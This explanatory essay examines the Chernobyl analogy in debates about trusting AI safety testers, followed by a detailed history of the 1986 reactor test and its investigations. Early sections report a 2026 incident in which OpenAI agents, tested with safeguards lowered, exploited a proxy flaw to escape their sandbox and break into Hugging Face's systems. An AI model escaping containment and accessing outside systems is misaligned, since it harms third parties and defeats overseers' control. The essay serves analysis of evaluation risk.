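# Accidents during safety tests and trust in the testers: the Chernobyl analogy in debates about AI

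## What is the Chernobyl argument about AI testers, and who makes it?

On 26 April 1986, reactor number four at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded while its operators were running a safety test. They were testing a backup source of electricity for the reactor's cooling pumps. The explosion and the fire that followed spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and "Chernobyl" has been shorthand for technological disaster ever since.

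Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their products for safety. According to the Chernobyl argument about AI testers, this testing should not reassure us, because the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test. Someone who already distrusts AI developers can go further and suspect that the testers will themselves cause the disaster they want to prevent.

In July 2026, a test of AI models harmed people who had no part in it, as the test at Chernobyl had. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

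### Danger, competence and honesty

The argument is short because it runs together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The danger claim is that testing a hazardous technology itself adds serious risk. In a weak form, this is hard to deny, because a test can push a system into a state it would seldom reach in ordinary use, and the people running it may have to switch off protections that would interfere. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), published on the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, made the weak claim that capable AI models can pose serious cybersecurity risks even during tests for defensive or research purposes. It did not mention Chernobyl.

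An argument for less testing must also meet three conditions. The test must be able to harm people outside it. The accident must be unlikely to have happened without the test, since a test that exposes a fault which ordinary operation would have exposed a year later has mostly made the accident happen sooner. And tests must add more risk than they remove by finding faults before a technology goes into use. Nobody objects when car makers wreck a car in every crash test, because the damage stays inside the test hall and the results make the next model safer.

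The competence claim is that an accident during a test shows that the testers cannot manage the hazard. This holds only if the accident came from something the testers controlled and should have understood, rather than from a defect that someone else hid from them. The failing must also persist, because an organisation that changes its methods after an accident may be safer than one that has merely been lucky.

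Chernobyl can show that trained people working towards a safety goal are capable of causing a catastrophe. But the conduct of a Soviet reactor crew is not evidence about the engineers of an American software company, so how likely a particular AI company is to do the same has to be judged from that company's own record.

The honesty claim is that nobody should believe what testers report when they have a stake in the result. It holds only if the testers stand to gain from a good result, the prospect of gain changes what they measure or report, and outsiders cannot catch them. An explosion establishes none of this, because the outcome of a test doesn't determine whether testers report it honestly. If Chernobyl bears on honesty at all, the evidence is mainly that Soviet institutions withheld what they knew about the reactor before the accident. Ioannis Sidiropoulos, a legal consultant writing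 in the Greek newspaper To Vima for the fortieth anniversary of the disaster in 2026, notes that critical information about the reactor's behaviour did not circulate widely, which limited what its operators could decide.

These claims call for conflicting remedies. The danger claim, if true, is a reason to run fewer tests or contain them better, while the honesty claim is a reason for more tests, run by people the developer does not pay. A critic who holds both has to explain how to test more without adding danger. A critic can also consistently think that AI testers are skilled and truthful but that their work is dangerous.

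### What testing means in AI

A safety test is a planned trial to find out whether a system, or a device that protects it, works as intended. Such tests are routine in high-hazard industries, where one failure can kill many people or do lasting damage, such as nuclear power, aviation and chemicals. In the Chernobyl safety test, the staff wanted to know whether a turbine, slowing down after they had cut off its steam, would still generate enough electricity to run the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators reached full capacity.

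The tester is whoever designs, runs or reports a test, which can be the technology's maker, its operator, a contractor or an independent body. AI has all of these kinds of tester, and several often work on the same model. OpenAI was testing its own models in July 2026. It then brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had separately evaluated the hacking ability of one of the models. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field. According to an interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), independent evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before its launch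 and now sometimes have as little as five days.

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and developers often run one before release. ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the July incident, measures whether a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. It measures the size of a hazard, whereas the Chernobyl staff were checking a protective feature. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company then uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs before public release.

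Many evaluations now involve AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a computer or a browser. Because an agent's actions can affect outside systems, testers run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain those effects. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. In this evaluation, OpenAI's sandbox gave the agents no direct internet access, but they had to be able to install software, so the company let them download packages through an internal server connected to the internet. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get out of the sandbox.

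Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a released model from doing harmful things. Training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Filters, which developers often call classifiers, are separate programs that look for dangerous activity and block it. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had run the evaluation without the filters it uses in its products.

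Testers who want to know the worst that a model could do have to remove its safeguards, and OpenAI describes the purpose of the practice as estimating "maximal" capability. If a model refuses to break into a practice computer, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have done the job. A score of zero might mean that it was either unable or unwilling. This matters because safeguards can fail, as when a user finds a form of words that gets around the refusals, or a thief copies the model and strips out its protections. Only a model that lacked the ability would still be harmless then. To an outsider, removing the safeguards can look reckless, and it is the detail that most readily brings Chernobyl to mind, since the reactor's operators had also disabled protective systems for their test, though how much that contributed to the explosion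 is disputed.

Testing a model without safeguards makes it more dangerous during the test than it will be when released. Axios points out that the public versions have stronger safeguards against attacks of this kind, and that OpenAI, like other companies, had deliberately turned them down. With refusals weakened and filters off, outsiders depend almost entirely on the sandbox and whoever is watching it for protection. According to Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), nothing was left to stop the models from trying to break out. Such tests therefore need unusually good containment, and a critic can accept the case for running them while doubting that companies have provided that containment.

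### Who invokes Chernobyl, and for what

References to Chernobyl are common in debates about AI. Most of them have nothing to do with the test.

People most often use "Chernobyl" as a name for an AI catastrophe still to come. The best-known recent example is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, a Guardian interview published on 3 November, reported Hinton's warning that AI could set off a major incident before the end of 2027, perhaps by temporarily knocking out the power supply or the financial system. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes his prediction from that interview: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". The scenario is an AI-powered attack on energy systems, not necessarily a nuclear accident. The world could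 recover from it, but it would frighten leaders into paying attention. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, carried a similar warning from Hinton on Channel 4 News later that month.

Hinton cites the agents that broke out of their sandboxes during tests in 2026 as evidence of what AI agents can now do. Hinton is warning about the technology, not about the reliability of the people testing it.

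Others use the name Chernobyl for the public reaction to a catastrophe. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*, an article from early 2025, argues that a single large AI disaster could turn the public against AI, as reactor accidents turned people against nuclear power. It cites statistical work linking the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. The article opposes the Chernobyl argument on testing. It objects to cuts to the US government's AI Safety Institute and calls evaluations of the most advanced models a critical first step. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, from early 2026, relays reporting by The Economist that company leaders also fear a backlash.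 In the same piece, Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers the precedent of the Hindenburg fire, which ended public interest in airships.

A smaller group of writers looks at what went wrong in 1986, but they disagree about the lessons. Of these, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) discuss the test most directly, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They write that an "inadequately prepared night shift crew" mishandled it, and they use the case to show that catastrophes can happen even without competitive pressure to hurry. To make organisations safer, they recommend internal and external audits, several layers of defence, and a strong safety culture, meaning attitudes and practices that put safety first. Their account supports the idea that an ill-prepared organisation can turn a test into a disaster, but not the idea that safety testing is worthless, and their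 proposals would increase the amount of checking.

Sidiropoulos gives a different account of the same night, in which the regional electricity grid was under strain, there was pressure to maintain output, and the delayed test resumed at an hour when staffing and oversight were thin. Sidiropoulos sees people trying to satisfy conflicting demands inside a rigid hierarchy. This is compatible with Hendrycks and colleagues' view of Chernobyl as an accident without commercial competition, since a state can put as much pressure on its engineers as a market can, but the lesson depends heavily on which facts a writer picks out. Sidiropoulos draws a lesson about governance and incentives, and says outright that AI systems do not fail the way nuclear reactors do.

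*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) draws a lesson about design from Chernobyl. In its account, early reactors had inherent weaknesses, and the safety devices that engineers added to control them failed at Chernobyl. The paper compares this with the usual way of building AI, in which developers make a model capable before training it to behave well, and proposes building values into the training data from the beginning. The safety test is not part of the argument. If this account of Chernobyl is right, the competence claim is somewhat weaker, because the fault lay largely in a reactor that the testers had not designed.

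Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent advocates of halting the development of advanced AI, went further in January 2025 and argued that AI companies fall below even Chernobyl's standard of safety. Among well-known authors' uses of the analogy, his most directly attacks the competence of AI developers. He compares how much care the two industries take, so his argument doesn't depend on the reactor having exploded during a safety test. By contrast, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) presents the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model for AI firms.

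The remaining claim, that the test itself was the danger, appears without qualification in *Chernobyl*, an unsigned entry on a minor website called You On AI Field Guide. It says the disaster was "caused not by the reactor but by the safety test". The entry argues that safety measures generally create new ways for a system to fail, and gives maintenance errors during precautionary aircraft inspections as another example. Yet even this entry does not make the full Chernobyl argument. It applies the pattern to workplaces that use AI, where a mandatory code review, for example, can become a bottleneck that people rush through. It advises organisations to keep their safety measures and watch them for faults, but does not discuss whether anyone should believe an AI company's test results.

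Hendrycks and colleagues make a more careful version of the claim that tests can be dangerous, separately from their remarks on Chernobyl. They discuss "gain-of-function" research, a term from virology for work that makes something more dangerous in order to study it. Researchers might deliberately train an AI system to be harmful to learn its limits, then find capabilities that are much more dangerous than they expected and hard to contain. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such work can yield useful insights, but suggest that it may be prudent only under strict safety procedures and oversight, with a commitment to share information responsibly.

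No prominent author appears to have argued in print that, because Chernobyl exploded during a safety test, people should not trust AI developers or their evaluators. It is fairer to call the argument a common inference, which a reader of the news in 2026 could easily draw unaided, than anyone's published thesis. Most writers who invoke Chernobyl have other worries, and most criticism of AI testing doesn't mention the accident.

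Some of those doubts concern the tests themselves rather than danger, competence or honesty. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, reported that governments and companies were relying on tests that were "far from ready". On that view, a careful and honest tester working in perfect containment could still give false reassurance, because the test does not measure what people think it measures. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a passed test, but it does not depend on the Chernobyl accident.

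## What happened during the Chernobyl test, and did the test cause the explosion?

### What the test was for

A reactor needs cooling even after its chain reaction has stopped, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. The engineers hoped that the turbine, as it slowed down, would keep the cooling pumps running until the diesel generators were ready. This slowing is known as the turbine rundown. According to Chernobyl Gallery, a website about the disaster, the generators needed about a minute, and analysis suggested that the rundown might drive the pumps for 45 seconds of it.

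The fullest account of the test is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after INSAG, the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INSAG wrote the report to correct its own 1986 account. The report includes two Soviet reports as annexes, one by a commission under N. A. Shteynberg and the other by a working group under A. A. Abagyan.

Shteynberg's commission traced the idea of driving pumps with a slowing turbine to the reactor's chief design engineer. It had become part of the design of RBMK reactors, the Soviet type used at Chernobyl. In the worst accident the designers provided for, a large pipe would break and the plant would lose all its power. The slowing turbine would then drive pumps that fed water to the damaged part of the reactor. Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without a test of this safety feature, and the plant relied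 on it for more than two years without proof that it worked there. The commission thought the test should have been an integral part of the trials before the reactor went into operation.

The staff had tried three times before. In 1982, at the neighbouring Unit 3, the generator could not supply adequate current for long enough, and the engineers had to improve the equipment that regulates its output. They ran tests with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. According to an extract from David Mosey's book *Reactor Accidents* in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the voltage still fell too quickly in 1985, and the 1986 test was to try out two new voltage regulators.

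According to *Prelude*, a post on a specialist blog, the 1985 run took place on Unit 4 in November and followed almost the same programme as the 1986 test. Shteynberg's commission describes the same main features in both years. The slowing turbine was to power two main pumps on each side of the reactor, and staff were to isolate the emergency cooling system. The reactor was intact after the 1985 run, which is good evidence that the plan alone was not enough to destroy it.

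Few people were involved in the test plan. *Prelude* credits it to Grigori Metlenko of the state engineering enterprise Dontekhenergo, in consultation with Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer. Dyatlov later wrote that he had drawn it up himself. According to a Soviet document in the National Security Archive at George Washington University, the chief engineer, Fomin, approved the plan, and the plant's director took no part in drafting it.

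Those involved regarded the Chernobyl test as an electrical test. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency links this view to poor communication between the test team and the people responsible for the reactor, which left the operators unaware of the nuclear risks. Shteynberg's commission rejected the label because the test changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with protective systems. It thought that the reactor's designers and the regulator should have approved the programme, although the safety regulations of the time did not require the plant to ask them. The commission found nothing wrong with the main idea of the test, but it faulted the people who wrote the programme for not knowing how an RBMK would behave in the conditions they were planning.

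### How an RBMK could run away

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei. Each split, or fission, releases heat and more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Engineers write *k* for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is exactly one, the power stays steady. Reactivity is defined as (*k* − 1)/*k*, so it is zero at steady power, positive when the chain reaction is growing and negative when it is shrinking.

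Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons. Ordinary water flows up through about 1,660 fuel channels, carries off the heat and boils into steam for the turbines. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it turns to steam, much less of it remains in the channel to absorb them. The graphite still slows the neutrons, so more of them cause fission.

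The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when steam replaces water in the core. When it is positive, more steam means more power, which makes more steam. In a fresh RBMK core it was negative, because the core held about 240 extra neutron absorbers. As the fuel burned up, the designers allowed the plant to remove them, and by 26 April 1986 only one remained.

The designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would ultimately shut the reactor down. Calculations from 1980 onwards instead gave a rise in reactivity of about five β, where β is the share of neutrons, well under one percent, that emerge seconds after a fission instead of immediately. These delayed neutrons make a reactor slow enough to control. Once reactivity exceeds one β, the chain reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

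A second effect works against the first. As fuel heats up, it captures more neutrons without splitting, which lowers reactivity. This was enough to keep an RBMK stable near full power, but not at low power. Dyatlov explained in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991 that the same rise in power produces a far larger volume of extra steam at low power. Shteynberg's commission found that nobody had calculated or measured the void coefficient below half power before the accident, and that the designers had set no minimum operating power.

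Reducing a reactor's power also causes xenon poisoning, a buildup of xenon-135 that strongly absorbs neutrons and lowers the power further. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 within hours. At steady high power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators reduce the power, the iodine already in the core keeps decaying into xenon, but fewer neutrons are left to destroy it, so the xenon builds up for some hours. Operators compensate by pulling out control rods, which also absorb neutrons.

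The operating reactivity margin (ORM) measures how much control the inserted rods still provide, counted in equivalent full rods. An ORM of 15 means that withdrawing all the rods still in the core would add as much reactivity as withdrawing 15 standard rods. The reactor had 211 rods. The plant's rules required the chief engineer's permission to operate below an ORM of 26 and required operators to shut the reactor down at 15.

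The operators could not easily track the figure, because a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to collect the readings and calculate it. They also misunderstood the limit's purpose. They thought it ensured that enough rods were available to keep power evenly spread through a very large core. They did not know that a low margin increased the void coefficient or could make an emergency shutdown dangerous.

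That last danger came from how the control rods were built. A scram is an emergency shutdown in which the control rods enter the core. Most RBMK rods had a graphite section about 4.5 metres long, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. When the absorber was up, the displacer kept water out of the channel, which made the rod more effective when it came down again. But the core was 7 metres high, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 metres of water above the displacer and 1.25 metres below it.

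When such a rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower part of the core rose at first, which is called the positive scram effect. The rods also moved slowly, at 0.4 metres per second, so they took about three seconds to clear the lower column of water and 18 seconds to go all the way in. Engineers had noticed the effect in 1983, but nobody had corrected the rods.

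The effect did little harm when enough rods were already partly inserted. Shteynberg's commission cited post-accident calculations of how a scram would have worked at different ORM values. At an ORM of about 30, the scram would have cut reactivity strongly. At about 15, the permitted minimum, it would have removed less than one β in the first six seconds. At 7, it would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

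### The 25th and 26th of April

Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance, and the staff planned to run the test while reducing power. They began the reduction at 01:06 on 25 April. By 03:47 the reactor was producing 1,600 megawatts (MW) of heat, half its full output. Xenon built up, and at 07:10 the computer calculated an operating reactivity margin (ORM) of 13.2, low enough to require a shutdown, but the operators kept the reactor running. Dyatlov later argued that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods and that the true margin was at least 15. The commission agreed that the calculation was unreliable but still counted the continued operation as a violation, though one that had no effect on the accident.

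At 14:00 the staff isolated the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required, to keep it from pushing water into the reactor's circuit. Also at 14:00, the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked to postpone the test because the grid needed the power. The reactor ran at half power for another nine hours with its emergency cooling cut off.

INSAG lists this long period at half power among the reasons for the later trouble, though the ORM figures suggest that it harmed the core less than one might expect. By 23:10, when the power reduction resumed, the xenon had passed its peak and the margin had recovered to 26 rods. Mosey points out that, because of the delay, the crew that came on at midnight ran the test instead of the one assigned to it. Fomin, the chief engineer, had left the plant during the evening.

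At 00:05 on 26 April the reactor was running at 720 MW, close to the 700 MW in the test programme. According to Dyatlov, the staff were supposed to hold it there. Instead they kept reducing power, apparently after a disagreement between two foremen. At 00:28, while they were switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 MW to 30 MW, one percent of full output. INSAG attributed the fall to an operator's error in 1986 but no longer did so by 1992, and the cause remains unknown.

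The operators began raising the power again so that they could run the test. Xenon was building up fast, and they had to withdraw many more rods to overcome it. At about 01:00 the power settled at 200 MW. Six main pumps usually ran, but the test programme required eight, so the operators started a seventh at 01:03 and an eighth at 01:07. The extra flow left less steam in the core. Because steam adds reactivity in an RBMK, the operators had to withdraw still more rods to hold the power.

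Analysts later used data recorded at 01:22:30 to calculate an operating reactivity margin (ORM) of about 8 rods. Abagyan's group calculated 6 to 8 rods, and a standard program that ignored the actual power distribution gave 1.9. Nobody in the control room had any of these figures at the time.

The staff closed the turbine's steam valves at 01:23:04, and the rundown began. For about half a minute, all readings stayed within the expected range. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the scram button. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. By 01:23:49 the instruments were registering a burst fuel channel.

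Shteynberg's commission reconstructed the rest of the accident. As the rods moved in, the power shifted to the bottom of the core and rose sharply there. Some of the fuel broke apart and burst the channels around it. The escaping steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, and the rods jammed about halfway down. With the channels open, water throughout the core flashed to steam, and the positive void coefficient drove the power up everywhere. Most witnesses reported two explosions.

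### Plan, improvisation and design

These circumstances had different origins and very unequal effects, though retellings often list them together as reckless acts. Based on the findings of INSAG and Shteynberg's commission in the IAEA report, they can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Condition | Origin | Part in the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling isolated | Test programme | None |
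| Eight main pumps running | Test programme, though the flow through some pumps broke operating limits | Disputed |
| Automatic scram on loss of both turbines blocked | Normal procedure at low power | Probably only delayed it |
| Low-water protection left at the wrong setting | Operators, against procedure | None |
| Test begun at 200 MW instead of 700 MW | Improvised after the fall in power | Made the reactor less stable |
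| ORM of about 8 rods | Operators' efforts to regain and hold power, against a rule they could not easily monitor | Made the scram dangerous |
| Large positive void coefficient | Design | Drove the runaway |
| Slow rods with graphite displacers | Design | Probably set it off |

Isolating the emergency cooling system did not cause the explosion or do any other harm that night, although the best-known part of the popular story is that the operators switched off the safety systems. The system was there to replace water lost through a broken pipe, and the instruments recorded no signal to start it. After the explosion, as Dyatlov remarked, there was effectively no reactor left to cool. INSAG accepted that the chief engineer was entitled to authorise the isolation and had done so. It fairly criticised the organisation for running the plant for hours at half power without a vital safety system,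 which it took as a sign that safety culture was absent.

The operators had disabled a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically (a scram) when its second turbine stopped. In 1986 INSAG wrote, "This trip would have saved the reactor." It withdrew the claim in 1992, after learning how the control rods behaved. An automatic scram at 01:23:04 would have inserted the same rods into the same core, and INSAG thought this might well have destroyed the reactor then. According to Mosey, the only likely effect of disabling the signal was a delay of 39 seconds.

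The staff had left on the protection against high power and rapid rises in power. The scram system was also in service and moved the rods as designed, yet it seems to have caused the worst damage. Chernobyl is therefore a poor example of people causing a disaster by switching off protection for a test.

The operators' most important improvisation was to run the test at 200 MW instead of the planned 700 MW. INSAG severely criticised them for changing the test on the spot when they could not get back to 700 MW, instead of stopping to think. Dyatlov disputed this in a second article, published in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995. He wrote that the reactor could have gone higher, but that he had settled for 200 MW because it was enough for the test. He had originally written 700 MW into the programme because he expected to check the main safety valves first, which needed a lot of steam.

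No rule forbade running at 200 MW, as INSAG later accepted. But if Dyatlov chose the planned figure for convenience, as he explained, the staff had no reason to treat a departure from that figure as a warning, because nobody had worked out a safe power level for the test. Shteynberg's commission thought that the accident "might not have happened" at 700 MW, though nobody had done the studies needed to confirm this. Dyatlov believed that an RBMK could explode at that level too.

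Even on his account, the return from 30 MW is hard to separate from the low ORM. To raise the power again despite the xenon, the operators had to withdraw rods that they would soon need for a safe shutdown. They broke a rule by letting the margin fall so far, but they had no usable reading of it and did not know that the rule kept the scram safe to use.

### Did the slowing turbine start the explosion?

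The test directly affected the reactor. Four of the eight main pumps drew their power from the slowing turbine, so they slowed too. Less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled, and because the reactor had a positive void coefficient, the extra steam raised reactivity. INSAG thought this steam had likely contributed to the power surge, and that inserting the control rods was probably the decisive factor. Dyatlov, however, wrote that the rundown had "no bearing on the accident".

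The evidence favours Dyatlov on the size of the effect. The flow fell by only 10 to 15 percent in 35 seconds, and Shteynberg's commission found no increase in power during the rundown. It cited Soviet and American calculations in which the extra reactivity was so small that inserting some of the rods a short way would have cancelled it. Dyatlov quoted a figure of 0.00024, calculated at the Kurchatov Institute, the Soviet Union's leading nuclear research centre. He estimated that replacing all the water with steam would have added 0.025 to 0.03, so the rundown added about one percent of that.

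The pumps might have done more damage if they had failed outright. Some investigators at first suspected that the water had been so close to boiling that the pumps filled with vapour and stopped moving it, and INSAG left that possibility open. But the pumps' designers found that this had not happened, and the monitoring system recorded a steady flow until the surge.

INSAG and Dyatlov also disagreed about the effect of the two extra pumps. INSAG believed that the high flow brought the water entering the core close to its boiling point, so that it boiled near the bottom, where a little more power would quickly make a lot more steam. Dyatlov replied that the higher flow also raised the pressure there, and that boiling began only near the top. Shteynberg's commission agreed with INSAG that the water was close to boiling, but it placed the steam in the upper part of the core and thought that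 running eight pumps had, if anything, hindered the runaway.

The evidence that the control rods caused the explosion is strong but incomplete. Abagyan's group compared three computer models of the emergency shutdown, built by different Soviet institutes. The power rose to about 80 times its starting level in one model, about 9 times in another, and only 3.5 times in the third. None reproduced the alarms that the instruments had recorded three seconds after the engineer pressed the button. Dyatlov answered that the recording system logged whole seconds, so the true interval could have been almost four seconds, which would fit one of the published curves.

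The lowest of the three figures came from the institute that had designed the reactor. In a 1990 study, it concluded that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, such as failing pumps or a leak, must have contributed. Shteynberg's commission rejected this because small changes in the starting data altered the results enormously, and because nobody had published proof of another cause in four years. The institute was defending its own design, and Dyatlov had spent almost four years in prison over the accident, which is a reason to give more weight to the commission and the instrument records than to either of them.

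The engineer's reason for pressing the shutdown button matters because, if he had seen the power climbing, something other than the rods must have started the surge. The commission could not establish his reason, but it found nothing in the readings that called for a shutdown. Dyatlov, who was standing about ten metres away, wrote that the foreman gave the order without any sign of alarm. He also wrote that the plan at the pre-test briefing was to shut down the reactor as the rundown began, so the order came about 36 seconds late. If his memory is right, the operators destroyed the reactor with a routine shutdown at the end of the test.

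INSAG took no firm position on what triggered the power surge, arguing that it did not matter much which defect came last when any of several could have been enough. That is sensible for improving the reactors, but the trigger matters for judging the test, because if the slowing pumps started the surge, the tested procedure was itself a cause. Most likely, the scram started the surge and the slowing pumps added little, but the models are too rough to rule out a larger contribution from the pumps.

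### Would the reactor have exploded without the test?

Dyatlov argued that cancelling the test at the last moment would have changed nothing, since the staff would have pressed the same button. He is probably right about the last minute, but without the test, the staff could have let the reactor shut down nearly an hour earlier, at about half past midnight. After the power fell to 30 MW, the operators had little reason to raise it again except to run the rundown test and a separate check of the turbine's vibration. The test was also why eight pumps were running.

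Shteynberg's commission suspected that by 00:30 so few control rods remained in the core that any scram (emergency shutdown) would have damaged it, but it wanted further studies before saying so with confidence. Shutting the reactor down earlier would have been safer. At 23:10 the operational reactivity margin (ORM) was equivalent to 26 control rods, and there is no evidence in the record that a prompt scram would have been dangerous then.

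The reactor could also have reached the same condition without a test. The commission described a scenario that broke no operating rules, in which a reactor running at full power with an ORM of 26 suffers a fault and its control system automatically cuts the power to between 200 and 300 MW. About an hour later, xenon could bring the ORM below 15, and any attempt to shut down the reactor could repeat the events of 26 April. The commission also cited calculations in which a large leak of cooling water caused an equally serious accident in a reactor in the state of Unit 4 that night.

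Dyatlov believed there had been near misses. Operators had sometimes seen brief alarms for high or fast-rising power just after a scram and had dismissed them as false. He thought they were real surges, too short for the slower recording instruments to catch. V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, a Soviet expert whom the commission quoted, called an accident like Chernobyl "inevitable". That is probably too strong, since these reactors had run for more than ten years without one. The most dangerous combination of low power, xenon and withdrawn rods must have been uncommon, or scrams from it must usually have ended less badly.

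The test was therefore a cause of the explosion that night, because it gave the operators their main reason to hold a badly poisoned reactor at low power with most of its control rods out. This supports the weak form of the danger claim, that a test can push a system into a hazardous state. It gives much less support to the idea that Unit 4 would have been safe without the test, because the reactor would still have had the same rods and void coefficient, and its operators would still have trusted the scram button.

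## Why did investigators move the blame from the operators to the designers?

The first official explanation of the explosion left out the flaw in the control rods. In late August 1986, four months after the accident, Soviet scientists and engineers told foreign experts in Vienna that the prime cause was an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. Six years later, INSAG concluded that the reactor's design deserved more attention and that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule.

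### What the Soviet delegation said, and what Soviet experts knew

The delegation disclosed the RBMK's positive void coefficient and explained that the staff had put the reactor into a state in which the coefficient could greatly strengthen a power surge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed*, published on 1 September 1986, mentioned both design flaws and operator errors in its headline. In its account, though, the operators tried and failed to stop a reactor that was already running away by inserting the control rods. It did not suggest that the rods might have started the runaway.

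INSAG issued its first report, INSAG-1, that September. Its members acknowledged in the IAEA's 1992 report that they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives. They also had no evidence to judge whether the rules the operators had supposedly broken suited the reactor. But they had warned in 1986 that it would be surprising if they had got every detail right, and their first recommendation was for designers to make plants as invulnerable as possible to operator error.

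Blaming the operators was convenient outside the Soviet Union too. According to Nuclear Engineering International's introduction to an interview with Shteynberg, Western nuclear professionals were then trying to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their countries. They stressed how much the RBMK differed from their own reactors, but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

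Some Soviet experts had reached a better explanation within days of the accident. On 1 May 1986, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov. Volkov blamed the design of the core and argued that inserting the rods had set off the accident. He sent the same argument to the country's leaders on 9 May. At the end of the month, a group from the Ministry of Power that included Abagyan named both the faulty rods and the operators' breach of the ORM limit as causes.

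In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government science council on the accident. According to Shteynberg's commission, the council paid too little attention to calculations that pointed to the design and blamed the accident entirely on staff errors. Aleksandrov's institute was the scientific manager of the RBMK project, so he was judging a reactor for which his own organisation shared responsibility.

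The Kurchatov Institute also prepared the report for the Vienna meeting. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that its staff had examined 13 possible explanations in May and June and found that only one held up, the descending control rods combined with the void coefficient. He said he still did not understand why the institute then gave a different account in Vienna. He also said that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had blamed serious miscalculations by the two ministries in charge of nuclear power. He assumes that ministry managers then persuaded the government to hide the true causes to save the industry's reputation. He is guessing about the motive, but Volkov's letter shows that the head of the institute had the alternative explanation almost four months before the meeting.

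### The trial

In July 1987, a Soviet court tried six men in the town of Chernobyl and convicted all of them. It sentenced the plant's director Viktor Bryukhanov, its chief engineer Fomin, and Dyatlov to ten years each in a labour camp. The other three, a shift director, the head of the reactor department and a state nuclear inspector, received two to five years. The foreman and the engineer who had pressed the scram button were already dead, and the authorities dropped the cases against them. No designer stood trial with the plant staff, although Dyatlov argued in his defence that the reactor's design had played a major part in the accident.

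About two months after the verdicts, at another IAEA conference in Vienna, Soviet experts acknowledged the positive scram effect for the first time. Analysts abroad had already suggested it. Some had tried to reproduce the explosion from the data the Soviet delegation supplied in 1986, found that the void coefficient alone could hardly account for so violent a surge, and looked for something that could have added to it. The Soviet paper at the 1987 conference still supported the official account, and Dyatlov remained in prison for another three years.

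### The Shteynberg commission

The Soviet nuclear regulator conducted the inquiry that led INSAG to change its mind. Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, had led the restart of the plant's surviving reactors. In 1989 he told the regulator's chairman that he and his colleagues had information contradicting the Vienna report. The chairman warned that an investigation could have serious political consequences, but appointed Shteynberg to lead one.

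The Kurchatov Institute and the institute that had designed the reactor refused to hand over the data recorded at the plant, and the commission could not get the operating logs either. Shteynberg instead got permission from the deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court for his team to work with the evidence from the criminal case, which the court kept in a separate room because the papers were radioactive. The team also obtained the contents of the plant's computer tapes, which specialists had deciphered on a similar machine at the Smolensk nuclear plant.

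The commission then checked the reactor against the Soviet safety rules in force when engineers designed it. According to its annex to the IAEA report, the rules allowed a reactor in which a rise in power could cause a further rise only if the designers explicitly proved it safe. They also required a shutdown system that would stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably whenever an operator pressed the button. Unit 4 met neither requirement. Designers had to list every departure from the rules so that the regulator could rule on it, but the safety report for Unit 4 listed none. The commission argued that the operating instructions therefore could not have matched the real reactor.

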